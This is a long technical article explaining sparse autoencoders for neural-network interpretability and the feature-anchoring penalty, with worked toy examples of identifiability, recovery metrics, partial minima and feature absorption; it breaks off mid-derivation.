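# Feature anchoring in sparse autoencoder training

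## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would it mean to find the true features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that breaks another neural network's internal activity into pieces. Feature anchoring is a way of training an SAE so that some of these pieces line up with concepts the larger network is known or believed to use. Ordinary training rewards only reconstructing the activity accurately using only a few pieces at a time, and many different sets of pieces can do this. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes an extra penalty that pulls a few of the pieces toward directions chosen in advance.

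### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, this list has 4,096 entries. Researchers often assume that the network represents a concept as a direction in the space of these vectors, and that the distance along that direction corresponds to how strongly the concept is present in the input.

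Take a toy network with only two numbers per activation. Let French text have the direction (1, 0) and legal language the direction (0.6, 0.8), both of length one. A French contract, with French at strength 2 and legal language at strength 1, then produces the activation

$$2\,(1,\ 0) + 1\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (2.6,\ 0.8).$$

Because the two directions are not perpendicular, measuring the activation along the French direction gives 2.6 instead of the true strength of 2. The extra 0.6 comes from legal language, an effect researchers call interference.

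A third concept, cookery, could have the direction (−0.8, −0.6). Three directions in two dimensions cannot all be perpendicular to one another. This is an example of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. The interference is tolerable if few concepts occur together, because an absent concept causes none. Real activation spaces also have far more dimensions than this example, and a space of several thousand dimensions can hold a great many almost perpendicular directions.

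### The network and its variants

An SAE has two layers. Given an activation $x$, it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_E\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D\,z,$$

and training adjusts the two matrices to make the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ small on average. (Working SAEs usually add constant bias terms, which Tang and colleagues leave out of their analysis.) Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Row $i$ of the encoder $W_E$ decides when latent $i$ fires, and column $i$ of the decoder $W_D$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. There are usually many more latents than entries in $x$: for Llama's 4,096 numbers, Tang and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072. The activation function $\sigma$ holds most of them at zero on any one input, and L0 is the average number that remain active.

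The toy concepts show why the encoder and the decoder are separate. Suppose the decoder columns are the three concept directions, and the encoder rows are (1, −0.75) for French, (0, 1.25) for legal language and (−0.8, −0.6) for cookery. For the French contract, the encoder rows give 2, 1 and −2.56. If $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into zero, the latents are 2, 1 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds (2.6, 0.8) exactly. The −0.75 in the French row subtracts the part of the first coordinate that comes from legal language.

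SAE variants differ mostly in the activation function $\sigma$ and in what the loss penalizes. All the activation functions described here either leave a number unchanged or set it to zero.

The oldest method in current use combines ReLU, which zeroes negative numbers, with an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$ to the loss. The penalty reduces the number of active latents, but it also shrinks those that should be active. For a single latent with a true strength of 2 and $\lambda = 0.4$, the loss $(2-z)^2 + 0.4z$ is lowest at $z = 1.8$. JumpReLU avoids this shrinkage because it leaves numbers above a learned threshold unchanged, and its penalty depends on how many latents are active, not on their size.

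TopK has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input. BatchTopK applies the same budget across a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. Matryoshka training adds up reconstruction errors at several nested scales, which Tang and colleagues write as several values of $k$, so a few latents have to give a passable reconstruction before others fill in the detail. None of these methods is always best. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in their critical survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, that BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK but has mixed results against JumpReLU on Google's Gemma-2-2B, when the test is how much the reconstruction harms the model's predictions.

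Transcoders and crosscoders have the same two matrices as an SAE but different inputs and target outputs. A transcoder takes the input of one network component, such as a block between two attention layers, and predicts that component's output, so its latents describe a step of computation, whereas an SAE's describe a state. A crosscoder joins activations from several sources, such as several layers, into one long vector and reconstructs them all from a shared set of latents. Because all three models have these matrices, any of them can be trained with a penalty on the matrices, such as the anchoring penalty.

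### What counts as a true feature

To ask whether an SAE has found the right directions, one needs an account of what the right directions are. Tang and colleagues adopt a strict form of the linear representation assumption. Every activation is exactly a weighted sum of fixed directions,

$$x = F\,a,$$

where the columns of $F$ have length one and $a$ lists the strengths of the concepts on the current input. No strength is ever negative, and each is zero on most inputs. A ground-truth feature is then a column of $F$, a direction that the network really uses for one concept. Finding the true features would mean having, for each column, a latent that fires when that concept is present and adds that direction to the reconstruction. The order of the latents does not matter.

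Real networks may not meet these assumptions. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some known features are not single directions, and that their theory assumes concepts occur independently of one another, which is often untrue in ordinary text. A more basic obstacle is that nobody knows $F$ for a real network. Researchers can generate artificial activations from an $F$ they choose and check an SAE against it, but for a language model, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, they have to argue for their interpretation of each latent by other means.

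Those other methods test different things. A latent may predict whether a text is positive or negative, and adding its direction may make the model write more cheerfully, even if it isn't the variable the model itself uses to handle sentiment. For example, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a direction that combined two components. One tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Editing along the combined direction changed the model's answer through a route that had been inactive before the edit, so the successful edit did not identify the mechanism the model normally uses.

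### Three ways a latent goes wrong

A polysemantic latent fires for several unrelated features. Tang and colleagues give a minimal example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents. The first latent's encoder row is (1, 1), so it fires for both features, and its decoder direction is (½, ½). The reconstruction is therefore (½, ½) whichever feature appears, with a squared error of ½. Someone who looked at the inputs that activate this latent would find two unrelated kinds that no single label describes.

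The second latent in the same example is dead, meaning it never fires, because its encoder row is all zeros. It could otherwise have taken over one of the two features. Dead latents also waste capacity in large SAEs, and practitioners have ways of reviving them, such as resetting them during training to point at whatever the SAE currently reconstructs badly.

Feature absorption is harder to spot, because the latents can look sensible. Suppose an SAE has a latent that seems to stand for dogs. It fires on golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds, but not on border collies, because a separate latent for border collies has absorbed that part of the concept. Someone browsing the strongest examples for each latent would give both tidy labels. But anyone who used the first as a dog detector would miss every border collie without any warning. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive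 latent doesn't prove the information is absent from the activation.

### Measuring recovery

When $F$ is known, Tang and colleagues score an SAE with two metrics. For each true feature, they take the absolute value of its inner product with every encoder row, with all vectors scaled to unit length, and keep the largest. This best-match similarity is 1 if the feature lies on the same line as some encoder row and 0 if it is perpendicular to all of them. The recovery rate, which they call GT Recovery, is the share of true features whose best-match similarity exceeds a threshold, typically 0.9 or 0.95. The mean best-match similarity, which they call Maximum Inner Product, is the average over all true features.

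Suppose three features have best matches of 0.97, 0.92 and 0.40. At a threshold of 0.9, two of the three pass, so the recovery rate is 67%. At 0.95, only one passes and the rate drops to 33%. The mean of all three is about 0.76 at either threshold. Since no similarity can be negative, the mean is always at least the threshold multiplied by the recovery rate. If every feature exceeds the threshold, the mean must exceed it too, so a table that reports 100% recovery and a mean below the threshold contains a mistake.

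Both scores measure only how well the latents match the true features, so an SAE with 16,000 latents can recover 1,000 features perfectly while the other 15,000 latents correspond to nothing. Relying on encoder rows can also give misleading results, as in the French contract example. The French latent measures French correctly, but its row (1, −0.75) has a similarity of only 0.8 with the French direction because the row is tilted to cancel interference. The legal latent also scores 0.8 for legal language, while the cookery latent, which never fires on legal text, scores 0.96 because the measure ignores sign and the two directions are nearly opposite. At a threshold of 0.9, legal language would count as recovered by the wrong latent. Two dimensions are an extreme case, and these effects weaken as the directions approach right angles.

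The scores can also vary widely with a single training setting. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a synthetic experiment with 128 true features and a threshold of 0.9, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept $k = 20$ latents per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. A researcher working on a real network would have to choose $k$ without knowing the recovery rate.

### Where SAEs stand in 2026

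Anthropic continues to use SAEs in safety work. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call them "a valuable tool". In the usual procedure they describe, researchers find a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, see which latents were active, and investigate those. An interesting latent can then serve as a probe for monitoring other transcripts, or as part of an attribution graph, a map of how internal features influence one another and the output. Der, Kamath and Thompson find this work unwieldy because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of which represent syntax or particular words. Averaging the activations over a whole conversational turn before training the SAE reduced the number. A judging model preferred the resulting descriptions 77% of the time, although they were worse at picking out one turn from ten (74%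 against 95%). SAEs also have uses beyond interpretation. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses them to select data for teaching language models to follow instructions.

For some jobs, simpler methods work better than an SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark on controlling which language a model answers in, where a direction computed straight from the activations scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the gap may not be due to the SAE alone. They advise trying a supervised probe first when the prediction target is already known, and keeping SAEs for exploration, where the same features can be reused for many questions. This advice is a little awkward for anchoring, which starts from concepts somebody already knows, so anchoring's value would have to come from its effect on the rest of the dictionary.

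The large laboratories have meanwhile lowered their ambitions for the research programme that produced SAEs. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic. That team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer tools also compete with SAEs for the same tasks. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the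 activation from the description. Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

Cammarata (2026) goes further and questions superposition itself, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the classic evidence for it was misread and that researchers can study a network's neurons directly. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of each neuron, counted separately) have one main job. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also finds that neurons are sparse and can be described concisely. If these papers are right, there is much less reason to train a sparse autoencoder to interpret a network.

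Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more hopeful about SAEs. They compared dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two large embedding models. Many features in the small dictionaries recurred in all the larger ones, and large enough SAEs contained both general features and the more specific features that fall under them. According to their theory, larger SAEs recover more of the network's basic features, starting with the most common. We would expect this stability if the features were real, but it doesn't prove that they are, since SAEs trained with the same objective may also share errors caused by that objective.

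## How can reconstruction succeed while the true features are missed?

An SAE can reconstruct perfectly and still miss the true features, because many other dictionaries also allow perfect reconstruction. It can also miss them by stalling at a poor reconstruction that training cannot improve by changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone. An SAE that finds the true features but lists them in a different order or at a different scale has not failed, because these differences are harmless.

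### Order and scale

Swapping two latents, along with their encoder rows and decoder columns, leaves an SAE's output unchanged. With ReLU, so does doubling an encoder row and halving the matching decoder column. *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) allows negative concept strengths, so it also treats a flipped sign as harmless. A flipped sign does matter in an SAE, because latents are never negative and a flipped one would fire on the wrong inputs.

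Scale matters once the loss contains an L1 penalty. Halving a latent and doubling its decoder column halves that latent's penalty without changing the output, and repeating this drives the penalty toward zero. Gribonval and Schnass prevent this by fixing the length of every dictionary column. Many SAE implementations do the same, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory.

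*Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* (Sun and Huang, 2025) defines a dictionary as identifiable under a given criterion if every optimal solution matches it up to order and scale. Exact reconstruction alone never makes a dictionary identifiable, because if $X = AS$ splits the data into a dictionary $A$ and strengths $S$, then $X = (AW^{-1})(WS)$ is equally exact for any invertible matrix $W$.

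### A wrong dictionary with perfect reconstruction

Let the true features be $e_1 = (1, 0)$ and $e_2 = (0, 1)$. Turn these axes by 45 degrees to get

$$u = (0.71,\ 0.71), \qquad v = (0.71,\ -0.71),$$

where 0.71 stands for $1/\sqrt{2}$. Now build an SAE with four ReLU latents, whose encoder rows and decoder columns are both $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$. For any input $x$, at most one latent of the pair $u$, $-u$ fires, and the pair together contributes $(u\cdot x)\,u$. The other pair contributes $(v\cdot x)\,v$. Since $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and of length one, these two pieces add up to $x$.

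The SAE therefore reconstructs every point in the plane exactly. But each of its latents has a similarity of only 0.71 with the nearest true feature, so the recovery rate is 0% at a threshold of 0.9. Infinitely many rotations besides the 45-degree one reconstruct the plane just as well.

The same construction works in any number of dimensions, with two latents per dimension. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the construction needs 8,192 latents, one-sixteenth of the 131,072 that Tang and colleagues trained.

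*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the linear version of this result and applies it to evaluation. Rotating the latents doesn't affect the accuracy of a linear probe that reads all of them, because rotating the probe's weights compensates exactly, but it can reduce the accuracy of a probe limited to one or two latents. Probing an SAE's whole latent vector could therefore give an excellent score to a dictionary in which no single latent means anything.

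### How sparsity tells the dictionaries apart

To reconstruct the input $e_1$, the rotated SAE needs two active latents, $u$ and $v$, each at 0.71, for a total activation of 1.41. An SAE with the true features as its latents needs only one, at 1.00. For an input with feature strengths $a$ and $b$, the total activation is $a + b$ with the true features and 1.41 times the larger of $a$ and $b$ with the rotated ones.

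| Input | True dictionary: active latents, total | Rotated dictionary: active latents, total |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 1.00 | 2, 1.41 |
| (1, 0.2) | 2, 1.20 | 2, 1.41 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 2.00 | 1, 1.41 |

The order reverses on the last row because $u$ points straight at the combination of both features. An L1 penalty therefore favours the true dictionary only if the features usually appear apart. Suppose a share $p$ of inputs contain both features at strength 1 and the rest contain only one, also at strength 1. The true dictionary's average total activation is $1 + p$ and the rotated one's is always 1.41, so the true dictionary has the larger penalty when $p$ exceeds 0.41. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that when two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

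A TopK budget can also fail to favor the true dictionary if $k$ is too large. With $k = 1$, the rotated SAE has to drop one of its two active latents on $e_1$. It then returns (½, ½) or (½, −½), with a squared error of ½, whereas the true dictionary makes no error. With $k = 2$, the rotated SAE never exceeds its budget, so its error is zero again on every input. The example is extreme because two latents are enough to describe any point in a plane, but in higher dimensions, a budget well above the number of concepts present can also let an SAE reconstruct inputs well with the wrong features. This may partly explain why recovery fell so sharply when the budget rose from 20 latents to 50 in the 128-feature experiment described earlier.

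### The theory, one feature at a time

Tang and colleagues set out to describe all the solutions of SAE training, along with those of transcoders and crosscoders. The full loss is hard to analyse because features overlap in unpredictable combinations, so they replace it with a loss that considers each feature alone. For an SAE it is

$$\tilde L = \sum_{d=1}^{n} \omega_d\,\bigl\|f_d - W_D\,\sigma(W_E f_d)\bigr\|^2,$$

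where $f_d$ is the $d$-th true feature. The weight $\omega_d$ is the probability that feature $d$ is the only one present, multiplied by its mean squared strength when it is present.

The derivation sorts inputs by how many features they contain. Empty inputs cost nothing, and inputs with one feature give exactly the sum above. (This step pulls the feature's strength outside $\sigma$, which is valid for ReLU and TopK. It fails for JumpReLU, where a weak feature may not reach the threshold.) Tang and colleagues then bound the contribution of everything else. If each feature is present with probability $1 - S$, and no input has a squared error above $C$, the true loss and the approximate loss differ by at most

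$$n^2\,C\,(1-S)^2.$$

For a fixed number of features, this bound approaches zero as features become rarer. But at the default setting of the paper's synthetic benchmark, $n$ is 1,000 and $1 - S$ is 0.01, so the bound is $100\,C$. The bound is uninformative here because both losses already lie between 0 and $C$.

A more serious problem than the loose inequality is that the approximate loss describes inputs with exactly one feature and ignores nearly all others. At that setting, an average input contains ten features, and only about one input in 2,300 contains exactly one. That is roughly 44 of the 100,000 samples in the benchmark's default dataset, or fewer than one for every twenty features.

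Tang and colleagues acknowledge that several of their results need $1 - S$ to be below $1/n$, which is 0.001 here. At 0.001, the bound only equals $C$. At 0.0001, it falls to a useful $0.01\,C$, but about 90% of inputs then contain no features.

### When is the loss zero?

The approximate loss is a sum of terms that cannot be negative, so it reaches zero exactly when

$$f_d = W_D\,\sigma(W_E f_d) \quad \text{for every feature } d.$$

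The condition requires the SAE to reproduce each feature when that feature appears alone, but it doesn't require any latent to match a feature. Tang and colleagues show a case with four true features where a trained SAE reached near-zero loss although none of its directions lined up with those features. The rotated frame above also meets the condition exactly, since it reconstructs every possible input. The basic claim of non-uniqueness therefore holds despite the problem with the error bound.

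Spare latents add to this freedom but are not necessary for it, although Tang and colleagues attribute it to having more latents than features. For example, $e_1$ and $e_2$ can be reconstructed with just two ReLU latents whose encoder rows are (1, ½) and (½, 1) and whose decoder columns are (4/3, −2/3) and (−2/3, 4/3). The reconstruction is exact because the decoder is the inverse of the encoder and no latent goes negative on an input with non-negative strengths. Yet each encoder row has a similarity of only 0.89 with its nearest feature, just below a threshold of 0.9. Making the two rows more alike lowers the similarity further, and the reconstruction can still be exact.

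All these examples rely on latents firing together, which the analysed loss does not explicitly penalize, since sparsity enters only through the activation function. For a ReLU SAE trained with an L1 penalty, the zero-loss condition therefore covers only the reconstruction term, and the L1 term would penalize the rotated frame for its extra activity. With TopK, $\sigma$ itself limits how many latents can fire, so the condition is much stricter. If only one latent may fire, reproducing $f_d$ requires a decoder column that points exactly along $f_d$, so every zero-loss solution has all the true features in its decoder.

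Even a perfect decoder does not determine the encoder. With $k = 1$, the encoder rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) pick the right latent for $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the decoder columns can be the true features. Each encoder row has a similarity of only 0.71 with its feature, so the recovery rate measured from the encoder would be 0% despite the perfect decoder.

Another theorem concerns the dictionary that training ought to find. Tang and colleagues set the encoder rows and the decoder columns both equal to the true features and show that the loss is close to zero. It isn't exactly zero because of interference. When feature $d$ appears, every latent whose feature has a positive inner product with $f_d$ also fires a little. With inner products of at most $M$, their proof gives

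$$\tilde L \le n^2 M^2 \sum_d \omega_d.$$

An SAE that always outputs zero has a loss of exactly $\sum_d \omega_d$, so the bound is informative only when $nM$ is below 1. With the benchmark's defaults of $n = 1000$ and $M = 0.1$, $nM$ is 100, and the bound is 10,000 times that loss.

The three-concept example of French, legal language and cookery shows that interference can make a false dictionary reconstruct better than the true one. If the encoder rows equal the three true directions, French alone also activates the legal latent at 0.6, which gives a squared error of 0.36. Legal language alone gives the same error. The false dictionary, a rotated frame of four latents, has no error on either. The tilted encoder rows given earlier bring the true dictionary's error on each single concept back to zero, so the error comes from the encoder used in the theorem, and the true decoder directions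 are still usable.

### Getting stuck

The wrong dictionaries described so far reconstruct well, but training can also stall at one that reconstructs badly. Tang and colleagues analyze this case using the structure of the loss. If the set of latents that fire for each feature is fixed, each latent is a linear function of its encoder row. The loss is then convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips) in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is held fixed. A function with this property is called biconvex. The SAE loss is only piecewise biconvex, because the firing pattern changes from one region of encoder weights to another.

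Biconvexity is a much weaker property than convexity. For example, suppose one latent has encoder weight $e$ and decoder weight $d$, and the loss is $(1 - ed)^2$. At $e = d = 0$, the loss is 1. Changing either weight alone leaves the loss at 1 because the other weight is still zero, but changing both to 1 reduces the loss to zero.

Such a point is a partial minimum, which Zhu and Boedecker (2025) call partially optimal in *Disciplined Biconvex Programming*. They stress that this is a weaker condition than being a local minimum, because the point may be a saddle, where some combined change to both blocks lowers the objective.

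Tang and colleagues illustrate partial minima with the two-feature SAE from the previous section, which has one dead latent and one with encoder row (1, 1) and decoder column (½, ½). With weights of 1, the two squared errors of ½ add up to a loss of 1, although a zero-loss solution exists. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce this loss, because the best decoder column for this encoder is (½, ½), the average of the two features, and the best activation for each feature with this decoder is 1.

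The point lies in a flat valley of equal loss, though. If the working latent's encoder row and decoder column both have the direction $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, its squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ on $e_1$ and $\cos^2\theta$ on $e_2$, which add up to 1 at every angle. The example is the case $\theta = 45°$, apart from a harmless rescaling. The valley extends to $\theta = 0$, where the latent represents $e_1$ perfectly and $e_2$ not at all. The partial minimum is therefore not a strict local minimum, and the random noise in ordinary training could move an SAE along the valley.

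How hard it is for training to leave this point depends on the activation function. The example combines ReLU with a budget of one latent per input, so a faint signal in the dead latent has no effect while the working latent fires more strongly. Every small change then leaves the loss at 1 or raises it. Without the budget, the point is a saddle. Suppose the dead latent has a small encoder row $\delta(1, -1)$ and a small decoder column $t(1, -1)$, with $\delta$ and $t$ positive. It then fires only on $e_1$ and moves the reconstruction closer to $e_1$, which lowers the loss by about $2\delta t$. There is no gain if either $\delta$ or $t$ is zero, so changing one matrix at a time never escapes the saddle.

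Resetting a dead latent changes both matrices by a large amount at once. If the reset points the dead latent at $e_2$, at full length, it activates more strongly on that feature than the working latent does, so it is selected even when only one latent can be active. The working latent then only has to represent $e_1$, and the loss can fall to zero.

Tang and colleagues tested resetting on their Llama SAE over 30,000 training steps. The run with resets after step 5,000 ended at a lower loss than the standard run. This fits their account, but it doesn't establish that the standard run had reached a partial minimum, because reviving idle latents adds useful capacity in any case. The lower loss also doesn't show that the SAE found more true features.

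### How common are such points?

The two-feature example is meant to be typical. Tang and colleagues state a general theorem about firing patterns that assign each feature to exactly one latent and give at least one latent two or more features. They claim that if some encoder can produce such a pattern, then a partial minimum with that pattern and a positive loss exists. They assume at least as many latents as features, so in their account, whenever one latent is polysemantic, at least one other has no feature and is dead.

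Tang and colleagues' proof contains an error. They start from any encoder with the right firing pattern, choose the best decoder for it, and then argue that the encoder's gradient is also zero. That gradient is a sum of vectors, one along each feature. They replace each vector with a number, the latent's activation on that feature, and the sum is then zero because the decoder is optimal. But an optimal decoder guarantees only that the actual gradient has no component along the encoder row.

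The problem is visible when the features have unequal weights. Suppose $e_1$ has weight 2, $e_2$ has weight 1, and the encoder row starts at (1, 1). The best decoder column is then (2/3, 1/3), and the gradient for the encoder row is (−4/9, 4/9), so tilting the row toward the heavier feature, $e_1$, reduces the loss.

The theorem fails in this case for every choice of encoder. If the latent's activations on the two features are $z_1$ and $z_2$, the best decoder column is proportional to $(2z_1, z_2)$, while the best activations for a given column are proportional to that column. Both conditions can hold only if $z_1$ or $z_2$ is zero, but then the latent does not fire for both features. The problem does not appear in the paper's example because the two features there have equal weights.

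If the features overlap slightly, a partial minimum reappears, but it is fairly harmless. With the weights still at 2 and 1 and an inner product of 0.1 between the two directions, there is a point where one latent fires for both features and changing either matrix alone cannot reduce the loss. The latent's activation on the lighter feature is about a fifth of its activation on the heavier one, and its direction has a similarity of 0.995 with the heavier feature. This latent is polysemantic by the theorem's definition. It would still count as an excellent recovery of the heavier feature, but the lighter feature has no latent of its own.

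Spurious partial minima exist, and the equal-weight example is a valid one. The stronger claim, that every producible pattern of this kind has a spurious partial minimum, is false as stated. The existence of these minima also doesn't show whether training ends up in them, and Tang and colleagues state that they offer no guarantees about where gradient-based training converges.

### Absorption

The last theorem is about feature absorption, as in the dog latent that misses border collies. Tang and colleagues start with a pattern in which each parent concept has one latent that fires for all of the concept's sub-concepts. They show that if an encoder can produce this pattern, some encoder can also produce the pattern in which one sub-concept has split off.

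The construction shrinks the dog latent's encoder row until its weakest breed falls below the firing threshold, then adds a latent that points at that breed. The proof needs a positive threshold. It doesn't cover plain ReLU, whose threshold is zero, because shrinking can't make a positive number negative. An encoder might still reach the same pattern by changing the row's direction.

More importantly, the theorem establishes that absorption can occur, but doesn't explain why training would lead to it. Absorption can even lower the approximate loss. Suppose four breeds have perpendicular directions and equal weights of 1. A single latent for all four leaves a loss of 3, and splitting off border collies reduces it to 2. The best solution, with a loss of zero, would have a latent for each breed and no general dog latent. The theorem is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that features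 occur independently, since a dog is present whenever one of its breeds is.

Sparsity can make training prefer the wrong features. Suppose a border collie activates a general dog direction $p$ and a perpendicular collie direction $c$, each at strength 1. The true dictionary represents the collie with two latents, for a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing along $p + c$ can represent it with an activation of 1.41. Other dogs still use the latent for $p$, which no longer activates on collies. The reconstruction is identical and the code is sparser. Sparsity helped to find the true features in the rotated frame, but here it favors the wrong ones because $c$ never occurs without $p$.

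### What classical dictionary learning guarantees

Long before SAEs, signal processing researchers proved that, under certain conditions, sparsity is enough to determine the dictionary behind the data. The oldest approach measures sparsity by counting non-zero strengths. If every sample combines at most $s$ of $k$ dictionary directions, and the directions are not too dependent on one another, the sparsest exact factorisation is the true one. According to Sun and Huang's summary, though, the proof needs on the order of $(s+1)\binom{k}{s}$ samples. For 1,000 features and ten per input, that is about $3 \times 10^{24}$.

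Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, reduced the requirement to about $n \log n$ samples for a square dictionary, which has as many features as dimensions. They assume noiseless data and feature strengths that are independent, symmetric around zero and mostly zero. With high probability, any exact factorisation of the data then matches the true dictionary, up to order and scale, if none of its directions is used more often than the most frequently used true feature.

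As with the rotated frame, the reason is that a rival direction's strengths are mixtures of the true ones, and a mixture of two features is non-zero whenever either is present. If each feature appears on 10% of inputs, the mixture appears on about 19%. Spielman and colleagues also give an algorithm that provably finds the true features, but it needs more data, around $n^2 \log^2 n$ samples, and works only when each input has at most about $\sqrt{n}$ features.

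Minimising the number of non-zeros is computationally hard, so much of the theory minimises the L1 total instead. Gribonval and Schnass proved that a square dictionary with nearly perpendicular columns is, with high probability, a local minimum of the L1 total among all exact factorisations, given about $K \log K$ samples for $K$ features. They also plotted the whole cost surface for a two-dimensional example with 1,000 samples, where each strength was non-zero with probability 0.7. The only minima were at the true dictionary and its reordered copy, even though many samples used both directions.

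Their theorem is local, so other minima may exist elsewhere. Wang, Wu and Yu (2019) partly address this in *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in $\ell_1$-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning*. A minimum is sharp if the cost rises at least in proportion to the distance from it, as $|v|$ does at zero but $v^2$ does not. For square dictionaries and noiseless data, they prove that if the true dictionary is a sharp local minimum, no other dictionary is one. A researcher with several candidate solutions could therefore test each for sharpness.

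Their result also covers non-negative strengths, which SAEs assume and which allow more overlap between features. Suppose every pair of features has inner product $\mu$ and each input contains $s$ of them. When there are many features, signed strengths require $\mu$ below roughly $1/\sqrt{s}$, or 0.32 for ten features per input. Non-negative strengths only require $\mu$ below 1.

However, the true dictionary does not always have the lowest average L1 total. Wang and colleagues construct a counterexample with two perpendicular features, each present with probability 0.67, whose strengths are usually close when both appear. By the same arithmetic as in the table above, the average L1 total is 10.74 for the true dictionary and 10.59 for the one rotated by 45 degrees. The features appear together on half of the non-empty inputs, which is often enough to give the rotated dictionary the lower total.

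These guarantees do not transfer directly to SAEs. A square dictionary rules out superposition, which is the reason for training an SAE. The classical criteria also require exact reconstruction and do not restrict how the strengths are computed, whereas an SAE has to compute them with a single matrix and a simple activation function.

Sun and Huang remove the first restriction. They prove that a dictionary with more features than dimensions is identifiable if the criterion combines a weighted L1 total with a measure of the dictionary's volume and the strengths vary enough to satisfy a geometric condition. For $k$ features in $m$ dimensions, a random sparse model meets that condition once the number of samples exceeds a constant times $(k^2/m)\log(k^2/m)$. With 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, the expression without the constant is about 9,300. But finding the optimum is NP-hard, and no known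 algorithm is guaranteed to reach it.

Some recent work, including *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), aims for identifiability in SAEs. Like the classical results, it looks for general constraints that hold for any set of features, whereas the anchoring penalty adds information about particular features.

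## What does feature anchoring add to training?

Feature anchoring adds a penalty that grows as a few chosen latents move away from directions fixed before training. The rest of the SAE and its training data stay the same. The penalty favors one dictionary over others that reconstruct equally well.

### Origin

The paper that introduced anchoring, now called *A Unified Theory*, did not include it at first. An earlier version, *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 5 December 2025), already had the zero-loss condition discussed in the previous section, but treated it as a condition for finding the true features. On that reading, the main danger was that training would get stuck before reaching an optimal solution, and the practical remedy it discussed was resetting dead latents.

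Feature anchoring appears in the abstract of the paper's second version, which Tang and colleagues posted on 13 January 2026. That version also describes a trained SAE that reached near-zero loss without matching any true feature. If some solutions that minimise the reconstruction loss are wrong, better optimisation is not enough, and training needs information from outside that loss. Tang and colleagues make this argument in an online walkthrough of the paper, where they present anchors as external constraints that "break the degeneracy".

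Tang and colleagues posted a third version on 30 January and had posted a fifth, under the current title, by 24 April 2026. The latest version lists no journal or conference, and there appear to be no public reviews. One version links to a GitHub repository with scripts for the synthetic benchmark and for anchoring, but in the latest, the researchers say they will release code upon acceptance.

### The penalty

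Let $r_i$ be row $i$ of the encoder and $c_i$ column $i$ of the decoder. Each anchor has an input-side direction $p_i$ and an output-side direction $q_i$, both of length one. With $k$ anchors, the training objective is

$$L_{\text{anchored}} = L + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Bigl(\|r_i-p_i\|^2+\|c_i-q_i\|^2\Bigr).$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, including any sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly moving away from an anchor is penalized. The paper also uses $k$ for the number of latents that TopK keeps active, which is unrelated to the $k$ here. In an SAE, $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the same vector because the network reconstructs its own input. The choice to tie the first $k$ latents rather than any others is arbitrary, since the latents are interchangeable before training.

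The penalty adds $2\lambda(r_i-p_i)$ to the gradient for an anchored encoder row and $2\lambda(c_i-q_i)$ to the gradient for its decoder column. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.001, this pull alone would halve the distance to the anchor in about 3,500 steps at $\lambda = 0.1$, or 350 steps at $\lambda = 1$. (Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, would give different figures.)

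The pull toward the anchors does not depend on the data, so it acts on an anchored latent even if that latent never fires. The anchors affect free latents only indirectly, through the reconstruction. When an anchored latent already explains an input, less of that input remains for the free latents to reconstruct.

Adding the penalty also preserves the piecewise biconvex structure from the previous section, because a squared distance is convex.

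### Direction, length and order

A penalty on the angle between a latent and its anchor would fix only the latent's direction. The squared distance also fixes its length. Suppose an anchored latent points the right way, but its encoder row has length $s$ and its decoder column has length $1/s$. With ReLU, the output is the same for every $s$, yet the penalty is

$$\lambda\left[(s-1)^2+\left(\tfrac{1}{s}-1\right)^2\right],$$

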